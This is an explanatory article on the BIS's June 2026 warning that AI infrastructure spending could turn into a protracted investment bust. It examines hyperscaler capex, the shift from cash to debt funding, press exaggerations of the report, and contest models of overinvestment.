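# The Bank for International Settlements' June 2026 warning about an AI investment bust

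## What the BIS said and what the headlines made of it

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is a bank whose owners and customers are central banks. On 28 June 2026 it published its yearly assessment of the world economy and named the sustainability of investment in artificial intelligence (AI) as one of four "pressure points". The BIS wrote that if returns disappoint, financiers could suddenly pull back and the boom could turn into a long bust. A sharp repricing of risk could then freeze lending to companies well outside the AI business. News outlets in several languages reported the warning, often in stronger words than the BIS used.

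### The bank and its report

The BIS was founded in 1930 and is based in Basel, Switzerland. Only central banks own shares in it. Its 63 members include the US Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the People's Bank of China, and the BIS says their countries account for about 95% of world GDP. Its *Overview* lists banking and economic analysis as its two principal activities. One department helps central banks manage their reserves of foreign currency and gold, and another researches the problems they face.

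The BIS has no power to regulate. It influences financial rules through the committees it hosts. The best known is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (BCBS), which writes the international standards for how much capital banks should hold. The BCBS states in its charter that its decisions "do not have legal force". The BIS's *Committees* page describes several such groups as setting standards "in the expectation that individual national authorities will implement them". A BIS recommendation about credit funds or data centre debt is therefore not binding until a national authority adopts it.

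The BIS's research side addresses the public through the Annual Economic Report. Hernández de Cos (2026), the BIS's General Manager, calls it "our flagship publication" in *Strengthening foundations for the future*, the speech presenting the report to the bank's annual meeting. Gulf Today's *World economy faces pivotal moment as uncertainty looms* (2025), an article on the previous year's edition, describes the report as an important gauge of central bankers' thinking because top policymakers meet regularly at the BIS. However, the web page of the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) carries a disclaimer that its views do not necessarily reflect those of the member central banks, so the AI warning is the BIS's own, not a joint statement by its 63 owners.

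The 2026 edition has three chapters. The AI warning takes up about five pages of the first, the BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), between discussions of oil prices and government deficits. The second and third chapters cover public debt and digital money, respectively.

### The economy in mid-2026

Those pages follow an account of why the previous year had gone better than forecasters feared. The United States raised its tariffs sharply in 2025, yet world growth ended the year close to what analysts had expected beforehand. This was partly because, after exemptions and trade deals, the average tariff rate importers paid settled at about 10%, compared with an announced peak of more than 25%. Chinese exporters also sold more to the rest of Asia, and the most affected US firms absorbed about two thirds of their extra costs through lower profits.

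AI also supported growth substantially. Spending on chips, data centres and power equipment lifted US investment, and the BIS cites estimates that it added roughly one percentage point to US growth in 2025. Asian suppliers exported more as a result. Optimism about AI also pushed up share prices, which encouraged shareholders to spend, and it kept borrowing cheap for companies.

Then, in late February 2026, war broke out in Iran and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz came to a standstill. The closure took more than 10 million barrels of crude oil a day off the market, about 13% of normal supply, compared with around 8% in the energy crises of the 1970s. World share prices fell 9% by the end of March and then recovered strongly. The BIS says this may be because investors expected the conflict to end soon and trusted AI spending to keep growth going. By the time the report came out, a ceasefire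 and the reopening of the strait had brought some relief. Jones's Reuters dispatch, *BIS says debt, AI boom and fragilities raise global risks*, quotes Hernández de Cos calling these developments "good news".

So the expansion had come to lean on AI twice over, through the spending itself and through the market mood that went with it. Against that background the BIS lists its four pressure points:

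- inflation that persists after the oil shock;
- AI investment that may prove unsustainable;
- financial vulnerabilities, such as high share prices and opaque lending;
- weak public finances.

In the BIS's account, the financial vulnerabilities would make either an inflation surge or an AI bust worse. *Global economic pressure points call for policy discipline* (2026), the BIS's press release for the report, points out that high public debt leaves governments less room to respond to a recession.

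### The companies and the money

Four kinds of company matter most here. Chip makers such as Nvidia sell the processors that run AI. Hyperscalers run very large cloud data centres; the BIS's five largest are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Some graphs in the chapter cover seven hyperscalers, and one in the General Manager's speech covers nine, so totals from different graphs do not match. AI labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, develop the most advanced models, which takes enormous computing power. Neoclouds are newer companies that rent out such computing power and usually carry heavy debt. These four depend on builders and equipment suppliers, including the engineering and construction contractors that put up the data centres, whose finances the BIS considers comparatively weak.

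Most of these companies' spending is capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Free cash flow is the cash a firm's operations bring in minus its capex. When capex exceeds that cash, the firm has to draw on savings, sell shares or borrow. Borrowing creates leverage, which magnifies gains and losses on the owners' own money.

Some of the borrowing is easy to see because the company issues bonds in its own name, but some is not. In off-balance-sheet borrowing, a separate vehicle owes the debt and a company services it through lease payments or purchase commitments. In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that commits to buy from it. The lenders are often out of public view as well. Private credit consists of loans that companies negotiate directly with investment funds, outside banks and public bond markets. These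 funds, like hedge funds and insurers, are non-banks, meaning financial firms that lend or invest but are not banks.

Credit spreads and the prices of credit default swaps (CDSs) both rise when investors think default is more likely. A credit spread is the extra interest a borrower pays over a safe rate to compensate the lender for the risk of default. A CDS is a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults. If losses follow, a fund that needs cash may have to hold a fire sale, a forced sale at depressed prices, which lowers the value of similar assets held by others.

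### The warning, step by step

Put in order, the argument of the BIS runs as follows.

1. The five largest hyperscalers are set to spend over a trillion dollars on AI across 2025 and 2026. The spending is outpacing their earnings and free cash flow, and some of them are issuing debt.
2. They may be racing because they believe that only a few companies will end up dominating the market. Such a race can lead firms to commit too much, and it leaves all of them exposed if AI pays less than they hoped.
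3. The returns could disappoint. Separately, shortages of electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment could hold up construction.
4. Disappointment could make financiers withdraw suddenly and "turn the capex boom into a protracted investment bust".
5. Share prices could fall hard. Households now hold more of their wealth in shares than in past decades, so they might cut their spending more sharply than after earlier falls.
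6. Suppliers and builders that had counted on the hyperscalers' orders could lose revenue and struggle to service their debts. Circular deals and leased data centres would make it difficult to tell who stood to lose what.
7. Falling share prices could lead lenders to think again about companies in general, including those with no connection to AI. The result could be "a corporate credit freeze", which would reach the smaller firms that borrow from private credit funds, and possibly the banks and insurers with money in those funds.

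The last three would probably overlap in time, and events other than an AI disappointment could set them off. For example, if central banks had to raise interest rates to contain inflation, asset prices could fall, with the same consequences for credit.

The spending and borrowing are already happening. The BIS also reports some early strain. Credit spreads had begun to widen "somewhat" for some AI firms, and investors had been asking for their money back from certain private credit funds. The BIS qualifies nearly everything else in the chain with "may" or "could". It gives no probability or date for an AI bust, beyond mentioning "downside risks in the near term". Its economists modelled the investment race, comparing a scenario in which AI meets expectations with one in which it disappoints, but they do not say in the chapter which they think is more likely.

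The BIS gave no odds for an AI bust, probably because there are so few earlier technology booms to count. It was willing to estimate odds for government bonds. Hernández de Cos told the annual meeting that severe stress in the US Treasury market within three months is about ten times as likely when public debt is in the highest tenth of its range as when it is in the lowest.

The BIS is also not pessimistic about the technology. It cites studies of individual tasks in which AI often saves workers between 20 and 50% of their time. In a separate box, it discusses how AI might affect growth and the natural rate of interest over decades. The natural rate, or r-star, is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. The worry about a bust concerns the next few years and the people paying for the build-out, so someone could accept all of it and still expect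 AI to transform the economy.

### "Bubble" and "2008"

The word "bubble" does not appear in Chapter I, the press release or the General Manager's speech. The BIS writes of "exuberance", "boom" and "bust", and uses "mania" only for the canals and railways of the nineteenth century. The phrase "cascading defaults" is also absent from all three, though it would be a natural shorthand for the trouble the BIS describes among suppliers. "Cascading" appears once, in a passage about energy costs.

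The press was less careful and used the word "bubble". According to the headline of *بنك التسويات* (2026), in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the BIS said that the AI bubble threatens growth and credit. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A surge in inflation and debt poses risks to growth and stability*, a machine translation of an Italian agency item, says that the report refers to a "potential artificial intelligence bubble". The OECD's *BIS Warns of Global Economic Risks from AI Investment Bubble* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents with an AI-generated summary, also uses the word.

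The paraphrase has some basis, since the BIS calls share valuations elevated and says that the AI boom resembles earlier episodes in which capital flowed in beyond what commercial returns could justify. But calling something a bubble implies that investors are already overpaying. The BIS says that investors will turn out to have overpaid if the returns fall short, and it leaves open whether that will happen.

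The comparison with 2008 has a firmer basis in the text, though many reports gave only half of it. The BIS observes that share prices and corporate credit rarely fall sharply at the same time, and gives two precedents: the global financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, which it calls the Great Financial Crisis, and the "dash for cash" of March 2020, when investors rushed to sell assets as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. It says a repricing this time "has the potential to be similarly disruptive". The comparison is therefore about shares and credit falling together, and it covers two very different events. The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026) quotes the words "similarly disruptive" but mentions only 2008 as the comparison, and its full headline says a bust could hit credit markets "as hard as the 2008 financial crisis". An article by 张 on the Chinese financial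 site Wallstreetcn, *国际清算银行：AI泡沫与“循环融资”崩塌，或成全球金融体系最大风险之一*, departs further from the BIS's wording. It attributes to the BIS, in quotation marks, the statement that the bursting of an AI bubble could have an impact on credit markets comparable to 2008. The original sentence refers to "an AI bust" and does not mention a year. The BIS does not settle how closely a bust would resemble 2008.

In the Fortune article *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*, Lichtenberg (2026) correctly notes that the BIS "stops short of calling the AI boom a bubble outright". But the headline drops the condition and describes the boom as "headed for a reckoning", and the article later refers, in its own words, to an "AI-financed debt bubble". It also quotes the BIS as writing that the tension between risk appetite and economic risks "could unwind abruptly". That sentence does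 not appear in Chapter I. A sentence in Hernández de Cos's speech begins almost identically, but there the tension "could thus resolve in a disruptive way", and it is share valuations that could unwind abruptly.

Another much-repeated line comes from a South China Morning Post interview with Zhang Tao, the BIS's chief representative for Asia and the Pacific. He said a correction could be "much faster than previous banking crisis episodes" because the parts of the financial system are so interconnected. *How AI boom exposes investors to risk* (Wu, 2026) presents the faster unwinding as a finding of the report as well. Chapter I does not compare the speed of an AI bust with that of a banking crisis, so the remark is best taken as one official's judgement.

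Other reporters kept closer to the text. Jones led with public debt, put AI second and mentioned neither a bubble nor 2008. Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* quotes the phrase "a protracted investment bust" and focuses on canals, railways and the internet, the comparison to which the BIS gives the most space. But it gets one detail wrong. It describes the private credit funds facing withdrawals as funds "with exposure to AI borrowers", whereas the BIS describes them as funds that cater to retail investors and does not say that those investors wanted their money back because of AI loans.

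## The spending and the turn from cash to debt

The BIS's total of over a trillion dollars for 2025 and 2026 already looks low. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a tally of company results, reports that four of the BIS's five hyperscalers (all but Oracle) spent more than $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 as a whole. Adding the roughly $220 billion that Amazon and Alphabet spent in 2025 brings the two-year total to about $950 billion, before counting Meta and Microsoft in 2025 or Oracle in either year.

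These totals cover all capex, whereas the BIS counts only the part related to AI. Amazon's plan, for example, includes robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). But Amazon says most of the money is for its cloud business, and its capex is rising from $128 billion to $220 billion in one year.

The four companies' plans for 2026 grew as the year went on:

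| Planned 2026 capex, $ billion | January | July | October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The small drop in October came from Microsoft, which blamed late deliveries of capacity by other companies, a supply problem rather than a sign of doubts about the spending.

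None of this group has published a number for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Phillips (2026) reports in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that Meta put off giving guidance but told investors it would "continue investing aggressively". Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in total. Gerut (2026) puts Alphabet's share at $300 billion in the Fortune article *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, but the company has promised details only with its next results.

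Alphabet spent about $31 billion in 2022. By the end of September 2026 it had committed to buy a further $924 billion of equipment, capacity and energy over several years, so it could not quickly cut spending back to its 2022 level.

Forecasts for 2030 are harder to interpret. In *Artificial intelligence, growth and financial stability*, a September speech in Mumbai, Hernández de Cos (2026) said the industry expects global AI investment to grow from around $500 billion to between $3 trillion and $4 trillion by 2030, which sounds like an annual amount. The BIS's June chapter attributes the same range to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, but plots it on a scale of cumulative capex from 2025 to 2030. If Fitzgerald is right about 2027, these four companies will have spent more than $2 trillion between the start of 2025 and the end of 2027, so the cumulative reading would imply a sharp slowdown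 afterwards.

### When capex forces a company to raise money

Until recently the hyperscalers had little need to borrow. In *Financing the AI boom*, a BIS Bulletin from January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) found that the five had long carried much less debt relative to their assets than other US companies outside finance. Their profitable existing businesses brought in enough cash to cover new investment. The Bulletin describes this way of funding investment as reaching its limits, because capex was growing both in dollars and as a share of revenue, and free cash flow had fallen behind it.

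This last comparison, which the BIS repeated in June, can mislead, because free cash flow is already net of capex. Suppose a company takes in $100 from its operations and spends $60 on data centres. Its free cash flow is $40, so capex is the larger number, yet the company has paid for everything itself. Capex overtakes free cash flow as soon as it uses up more than half of operating cash flow. The company has to find money elsewhere only when capex exceeds *all* of its operating cash flow, which makes free cash flow negative. (Dividends, share buybacks and maturing debts can bring that moment forward.)

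When the Bulletin came out, the hyperscalers as a group had passed the first of these thresholds but not the second. Several have since passed the second. Amazon reported free cash flow of $38.2 billion for 2024 and $11.2 billion for 2025. In its first-quarter release, Amazon (2026) reported $1.2 billion for the twelve months to March. This became an outflow of $7.6 billion for the twelve months to June and $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September. Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion over the twelve months to September, 29% more than in the year before, but its purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion.

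The others have moved the same way. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined free cash flow at $62.4 billion over the past twelve months, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta and positive only at Microsoft. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN, in *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支* (2026), calculates that cash capex at the four big cloud companies grew 108% that quarter, while operating cash flow grew 10.4%.

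Meta differs slightly because its profits are under pressure too. Meta (2026) reported that revenue rose 26% but costs rose 68%, which left operating income 37% lower than a year earlier. Its free cash flow was only slightly negative, at minus $2.12 billion according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026), and it holds over $82 billion in cash and securities. With those reserves, it can run a deficit for some time before it must borrow, but not indefinitely if it keeps investing aggressively, as it says it intends to.

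### Alphabet's third quarter

Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion between July and September 2026 and still spent more cash than it took in. The accounts, as Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, sets them out, look like this:

| $ billion | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating cash flow | 48.4 | 42.3 |
| Capex | 24.0 | 51.4 |
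| Free cash flow | 24.5 | −9.1 |

Profit and cash diverge because accountants spread the cost of a server over its useful life, which Alphabet puts at six years. A $6 billion order therefore reduces cash by $6 billion almost at once, but reduces profit by only $1 billion a year. Alphabet's depreciation charge for the quarter was $8.4 billion, about a sixth of its capex. The charge had risen 49% in a year, and it will keep rising as new equipment comes into use.

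The quarter's figures exaggerate the shortfall. Alphabet's operating income rose 30%, and operating cash flow fell mainly because $17.4 billion went into tax payments, unpaid customer bills, inventory and similar items. Alphabet attributes part of this to building up inventory for the complete systems it has begun selling, which are built around its own AI chips. Without those items, operations would have brought in about $59.7 billion, about $8 billion more than capex.

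That is only partly reassuring, because free cash flow was also negative in the second quarter, by $5.9 billion. To meet its plan for the year, Alphabet also has to spend $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter, more than even the adjusted amount.

To pay for this, Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes, a form of bond, and $12.4 billion of new shares. It bought back no stock. The $41.1 billion it raised was more than four times the quarter's shortfall, so it was probably raising money early for larger spending ahead.

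### Bonds and new shares

Aldasoro and colleagues expected companies in this position to borrow. Debt lets a company spread the cost of a data centre over the years in which the centre earns money. They argued that new shares were "neither timely nor cost-effective" at that point. AI share prices swing widely, and investors are willing to buy large offerings only during short periods. New stock also reduces existing owners' share of future profits, and they may wait years for a data centre to pay back.

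Five months later Alphabet did what the Bulletin had advised against and raised $84.8 billion in new equity, including $10 billion from the conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway. In its presentation for the offering, Alphabet (2026) said it planned to fund its investments "in a balanced way" from operating cash flow, debt and equity. At the time it planned to spend $180–190 billion in 2026. The following month it raised that range by $15 billion, to a level that S&P Global (2026) noted was well above what analysts had expected. Meta is creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control.

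This is good news in light of the BIS's warning. A company must pay interest on its bonds whether or not its AI investments make money, and it defaults if it misses a payment. Shareholders have no such claim, so if returns disappoint, they simply lose money. The more of the build-out companies fund by issuing shares, the smaller lenders' losses would be in a bust.

But Alphabet's offering does not show that selling shares is a reliable source of money. Alphabet sold its shares in a month when the BIS considered valuations elevated. The stock fell more than 11% in after-hours trading when Alphabet published its third-quarter results in October. One reason was weak growth in search advertising. The analyst Luke Lango, whom Gerut quotes, gave another: Alphabet now pays for AI "with shareholders' money instead of its own cash". The Bulletin's point about short windows still holds, because a company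 that most needs to sell shares after an AI disappointment would have to accept low prices, if it could sell them at all.

Bonds remain the main source of outside money. The BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), a box in its March Quarterly Review, reports that hyperscalers issued over $100 billion of them in 2025, before subtracting repayments of old bonds. That amount is modest compared with their capex, and cash from operations still funded most of that year's build-out.

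The BIS's June chart of debt issuance uses a Bank of America projection for 2026, since no full-year total exists yet. Alphabet alone raised $28.7 billion in three months, which gives some idea of the pace, as the whole group raised more than $100 billion in 2025. Neither figure includes what separate vehicles owe on data centres that hyperscalers lease.

Most of the bonds sold in 2025 run for more than five years. The March box describes this as an advantage because it locks in funding for projects that take several years. Long-term debt suits the buildings better than the chips, which account for most of the spending. Alphabet says about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment. A ten-year bond would outlast a server by four years, so the company would still owe the money after buying a replacement.

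As hyperscalers borrowed more, the price of insuring their debt through credit default swaps rose, especially for those with lower credit ratings. The March box attributes the rise to the volume of new bonds and to uncertainty over what the projects will earn.

### How much of US growth is AI spending?

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that US spending on data centres and chip factories had reached 1% of GDP by mid-2025. All investment in information technology, including software and ordinary office computers, had reached 5%, slightly above its peak in 2000. The 1% figure is rough because official statistics record the construction of data centres but not the equipment inside them. The Bulletin estimates the total from construction spending, using a rule of thumb that the building accounts for a quarter of the cost.

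How much investment adds to GDP growth depends on the change in spending, not on its share of GDP. If data centre investment rises from 1% to 1.5% of GDP in a year, it adds about half a percentage point to growth. If it then stays at 1.5%, it adds almost nothing. Spending therefore has to keep rising to support growth, and a plateau would remove that support even if no company cancelled a project.

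The Bulletin estimates that data centres and chip factories contributed an average of 0.4 percentage points a year over the three years after 2022. The estimate of roughly one point that the BIS cited in June covers only 2025, when spending was rising much faster, and "AI-related investment" may be a wider category. The BIS does not name the studies behind that estimate.

Both numbers probably flatter AI's effect on the US economy, because much of the equipment comes from abroad. GDP measures what a country produces. When a US company buys a $1 million rack of servers from Taiwan, statisticians add $1 million to investment and subtract $1 million as imports, and GDP does not change. Take a $10 billion data centre with $2.5 billion of building work and $7.5 billion of equipment, and suppose that $6 billion of the equipment is imported. Investment rises by $10 billion but GDP by only $4 billion.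 (The $6 billion is an invented figure for illustration; the true share varies from project to project.)

Aldasoro and colleagues say in a footnote that their figures may overstate the net contribution for this reason. The BIS's June chapter mentions a "sharp rise" in US imports of AI-related products, with about 60% coming from Asia, directly after the one-point estimate, but does not say whether the estimate accounts for those imports.

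If hyperscalers cut their orders, US imports would fall along with US investment, so US output would drop by less than the capex figures suggest. Asian exporters would bear much of the remaining loss. Hernández de Cos said in Mumbai that five companies brought in around 43% of South Korea's export earnings in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27% two years earlier. He added that much of the growth in trade in AI goods came from higher prices. Some of the increase in capex must therefore reflect higher prices rather than more equipment, and that part adds nothing to real growth anywhere.

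## Why competing firms may build too much

The BIS suggests that the hyperscalers' spending may partly be a race to be among the few companies that end up dominating the market. In such a race, the industry can build far too much even when each company's decision is sensible.

Economists call this kind of race a contest. Everyone pays to take part, and the losers do not get their money back.

### A race for one prize

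The following example is an illustration, much simpler than the model the BIS used. Suppose n companies compete for a market worth V, and each company's chance of winning it equals its share of total spending. (The arithmetic is the same if nobody wins outright and the companies divide V in proportion to what they spent.)

If a company spends x and its competitors together spend Y, it can expect to make

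V · x/(x + Y) − x.

It will keep raising x until one more dollar of spending adds only one dollar to its expected winnings. Differentiating with respect to x, this happens when

V · Y/(x + Y)² = 1.

The companies are identical, so in equilibrium they all spend the same amount and Y = (n − 1)x. Substituting this gives

x = V(n − 1)/n².

Together they spend V(n − 1)/n, which leaves V/n.

With V = 100 and five companies, each spends 16. Together they spend 80 and keep 20, or 4 each. If each spent 8 instead, their chances would be the same and each could expect to make 12. But if only four of them spent 8, the fifth could spend about 25 and expect to make about 19. An agreement to spend less would therefore be hard to keep, even if competition authorities allowed it.

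Suppose the companies spend the money and the market then turns out to be worth only half as much. The five take in 50 and lose 30. Two companies would have spent only 50 between them, so they would break even. The more companies compete, the smaller the fall in the market's value needed to wipe out their gains. For five companies, a 20% fall is enough.

The companies in this example overinvest even though none of them is too optimistic when deciding how much to spend. *AI and the global economy*, a BIS Bulletin from July (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), describes a different route to overinvestment, in which people expect too much of AI. The two problems can easily occur together. Over-optimism then makes companies overestimate the prize, and the race makes them spend most of that estimate.

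### The model behind the warning

The BIS's own calculations come from a richer model by its economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul. The June chapter used the model for one graph, and the full paper, *The AI investment race*, followed on 14 July as BIS Working Paper 1367. In the model, companies compete over time for "a few dominant positions". They can commit money early to get a head start, and they can pay with debt or through circular financing. In a bust, they may have to sell specialised hardware at fire-sale prices.

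BIS working papers present their authors' views, and this one carries the usual disclaimer that those views are not necessarily shared by the BIS or its member central banks. Central Banking obscured this distinction by calling the paper a "BIS study" in the headline of *Race for investment could turn AI boom into bust*. In Chapter I, the BIS adopted the paper's general argument and graph in its own name, but left out its estimates of how much companies overinvest.

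The competitors in such a race may be alliances more than single companies. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as, in effect, the flagship AI products of competing cloud businesses. A hyperscaler with a stake in a lab can gain from the lab's success and from selling it computing power, but it also risks losses if the lab fails.

### Committing early, with borrowed money

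A head start is valuable if it helps decide which company leads the market. Established companies may have an extra reason to hurry. *The AI investment race* cites a 1982 paper by Richard Gilbert and David Newbery, who showed that a monopolist can gain more from keeping a newcomer out than the newcomer would gain from entering. By the same logic, a company with a profitable search engine might spend heavily on AI to protect it, even if AI added nothing to its total revenue.

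Shortages also push companies to build too much. The BIS points out that when electricity and chips are scarce, companies try to secure future capacity through long contracts, which leave them more exposed if demand is lower than expected.

Companies that commit early have to decide how much to spend before they know how much AI will earn. Suppose the five companies divide the market in proportion to their spending, and the market is equally likely to be worth 100 or 50. If they could wait to find out which, they would together spend 80 in the good case and keep 20, or spend 40 in the bad case and keep 10. If they have to commit first, they plan for the average of 75 and spend 60, so they make 40 in the good case and lose 10 in the bad one. The average gain is 15 either way, but companies that commit early can lose money.

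Debt can make the companies spend more, because their owners cannot lose more than they put in. As an extreme case, suppose the five companies borrow everything they spend and lenders charge nothing extra for the risk. In the bad case, the companies default and the lenders take the loss. Only the good case matters to the owners, so the companies spend 80, as if the market were certain to be worth 100. If it turns out to be worth 50, the industry falls 30 short of what it spent. Counting the lenders' losses, the average result is now a loss of 5.

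Hyperscalers are far from this extreme because they still pay for most of their capital spending with their own cash, but a heavily indebted neocloud is closer to it. Rungcharoenkitkul cites a 1986 paper by James Brander and Tracy Lewis on this "limited liability effect".

When a borrower defaults, its lenders may end up owning data centres full of AI chips. The natural buyers are other AI companies, but in a bust they are short of money too, so the chips sell for less than they would be worth in use. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny made this argument about specialised assets in a 1992 paper that Rungcharoenkitkul cites. Low prices also reduce the value of the chips that other companies have pledged as collateral, which can force more sales. In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, the losses from fire sales grow with debt.

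Some of what the companies are building would hold its value better than chips. The Nightly's *What if the AI investment boom faces a chill that shocks markets*, a reprint from The Economist, says data-centre shells and new power capacity could have other uses, though most of the money goes to servers and chips. For now, a single bankrupt company's chips would probably sell quickly, because hyperscalers are short of capacity. A fire sale would happen only if demand weakened across the industry.

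### How one failure could spread

The working paper also includes a network analysis of the financial links between AI companies. To see why these links matter, suppose an AI lab has promised to buy $10 billion of computing power a year from a cloud company that also owns part of the lab. If the lab fails, the cloud company loses both a customer and an investment, and it may still owe money on the data centre it built for the lab. The cloud company could probably cope if the lab provided a tenth of its revenue, but if the lab provided half, the cloud company might fail too and leave its own suppliers unpaid.

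*The AI investment race* reports that a single firm's failure can spread in this way, especially in a more concentrated network. This result describes what could happen after a firm fails, not how likely a first failure is.

In the simple contest, two companies overspend less than five do, so concentration may reduce overspending. But if most of the industry's contracts and stakes involve a few large companies, trouble at one of them does more damage.

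### One and a half times too much, or three

Rungcharoenkitkul chose the model's parameters to fit data from company accounts and disclosed deals. Under what the paper calls a conservative baseline, companies invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. Where demand is less elastic, they invest about three times as much.

A third of the investment is excess at a ratio of 1.5, or about $330 billion of every $1 trillion, and two thirds is excess at a ratio of three.

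When demand is elastic, customers buy much more as the price falls, so new data centres bring extra money into the industry. When demand is less elastic, extra capacity mainly pushes prices down, and a company that expands gains mostly by taking customers from others. This is probably why the excess doubles. The simple contest is an example of this second case, because V stays the same however much the companies build.

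So the estimate depends heavily on how much more AI people will buy over the next several years if it gets cheaper, which nobody can observe yet. The data on deals are also weak. The BIS says in Chapter I that companies typically disclose the terms of circular deals and data centre leases poorly.

If companies really are in a race, the model's result that they build too much is easier to believe than its estimate of how much. However, the model assumes a race and cannot show that one exists. Companies in a race spend partly to take business from each other, so this assumption almost guarantees some excess investment.

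Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, offer another explanation for this kind of spending, which is that companies expect AI to be extremely productive. They start from the $380 billion that the five largest US technology firms spent on capex in 2025 and forecasts that this will roughly double in 2026. Their model allows for rare productivity booms, and they set the size of the boom to match the rise in investment projected through 2027. We cannot tell from the spending figures alone whether this or a race for market share is the better explanation, and both could be true.

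Wachter and Wachter write, however, that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with the spending. The two models differ on whether the investment is excessive, but in both it pays off only if AI turns out to be very productive. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that only a strong productivity outcome can sustain the boom, and that larger booms end in deeper busts.

### What the BIS's graph shows

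The graph in Chapter I relates the capex that AI companies commit between 2025 and 2030 to the sector's "net economic surplus". The BIS defines this as revenue minus capex and debt service. There are two scenarios:

- In "AI delivers", companies earn the full revenue.
- In "AI disappoints", productivity is 50% lower and part of the financing unwinds. Some partnerships between hyperscalers and labs break up, and there are fire sales linked to debt.

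As competition drives up capex, the surplus shrinks, and the BIS says it "could turn negative in adverse scenarios". Halving the prize in the simple contest roughly matches the second scenario but leaves out the financial damage. The 50% figure is an assumption chosen to show the effect of a large disappointment, not a forecast.

The term "net economic surplus" is also somewhat misleading. Revenue leaves out whatever AI is worth to its users beyond the price they pay. Debt service is a cost to the companies but income for their lenders, so it is not a loss to the economy as a whole. The BIS's notes do not specify whether debt service includes repaying the loans that financed the capex. If it does, the calculation subtracts the same money twice.

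The measure is closer to what would be left for the companies' owners. It is still useful for the BIS's argument because financiers care whether companies can earn back what they spend.

### Will a few companies really dominate?

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that high development costs favour concentration, which is one reason to expect few winners. A developer has to pay to train a model before it knows what the model is worth, and then has to keep paying to update it. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) goes further and calls the race "a winner-take-all game with strong network effects". Network effects make a product more useful as more people use it.

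The Harvard economist Jason Furman is doubtful about the network effects. He told Sweet (2026), in *Who'll win AI race?*, that AI companies' valuations and capex are what you would expect if they were trying to take most of the market, as Google did in search and Meta in social networking. But people had to join Facebook because their friends were there, whereas one person can use Claude while another uses ChatGPT, and so far it is relatively easy to switch. Furman also thinks the very best model may matter to fewer and fewer customers, just as only racing drivers need a car that does 500 miles an hour, with exceptions such as cybersecurity.

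*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) similarly argues that openly available models and software leave no company in the mass market with an advantage like Nvidia's CUDA software, which has tied many developers to its chips.

Businesses may find it harder than individuals to switch AI providers. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, think switching costs will most likely protect today's leading alliances even when better alternatives appear. They compare this to Google's position in search, but with much higher technical barriers, because companies build AI into their own systems. They also argue that a bust would not help newcomers much. After the telecom bust of 2001, new companies could buy long-lived equipment cheaply, but AI chips do not last long enough for that.

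Both views could be right about different parts of the industry. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) points out that leading chip makers may earn real cash while start-ups that sell AI applications become interchangeable. In that case the industry has no single prize, and an estimate that assumes one could be too high for some companies and too low for others.

The simple contest gives an idea of how much this matters. Divide the market of 100 into several equal prizes, and let the five companies compete for them one after another with the money they have already spent. Each winner drops out before the next round. (Derek Clark and Christian Riis analysed contests of this type in 1996, in a paper that Rungcharoenkitkul also cites.)

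| Number of prizes | Total spending | Gain if the market is worth 100 | Gain if it is worth 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | −30 |
| 2 | 67.5 | 32.5 | −17.5 |
| 3 | 52 | 48 | −2 |
| 4 | 32 | 68 | 18 |
| 5 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

If the market has room for two dominant companies, the competitors still spend most of what it is worth and would lose money if its value halved. If it has room for four, they would still make a profit after the same fall. The argument is therefore fairly robust if two or three companies will dominate, but much weaker if nearly all of today's competitors will do well.

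But companies' beliefs when they spend the money matter more than how the market turns out. If they spend 80 in the hope of dominating and then find that customers can switch easily, they will have to compete on price, and the whole market may be worth less than the 100 they expected. If Furman's doubts are right, AI's customers will benefit, but the people financing the build-out could lose money.

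### Too much for whom?

The simple contest makes the race look more wasteful than it is, because it ignores what the extra data centres produce. If the industry's revenue is instead 20 times the square root of its total capex, capex of 100 brings in 200 and capex of 324 brings in 360.

A single owner of the whole industry would spend 100 and make a profit of 100, the largest possible. Five competitors who divide the revenue in proportion to their spending would spend 324 in total, more than three times the most profitable amount, and make a combined profit of only 36.

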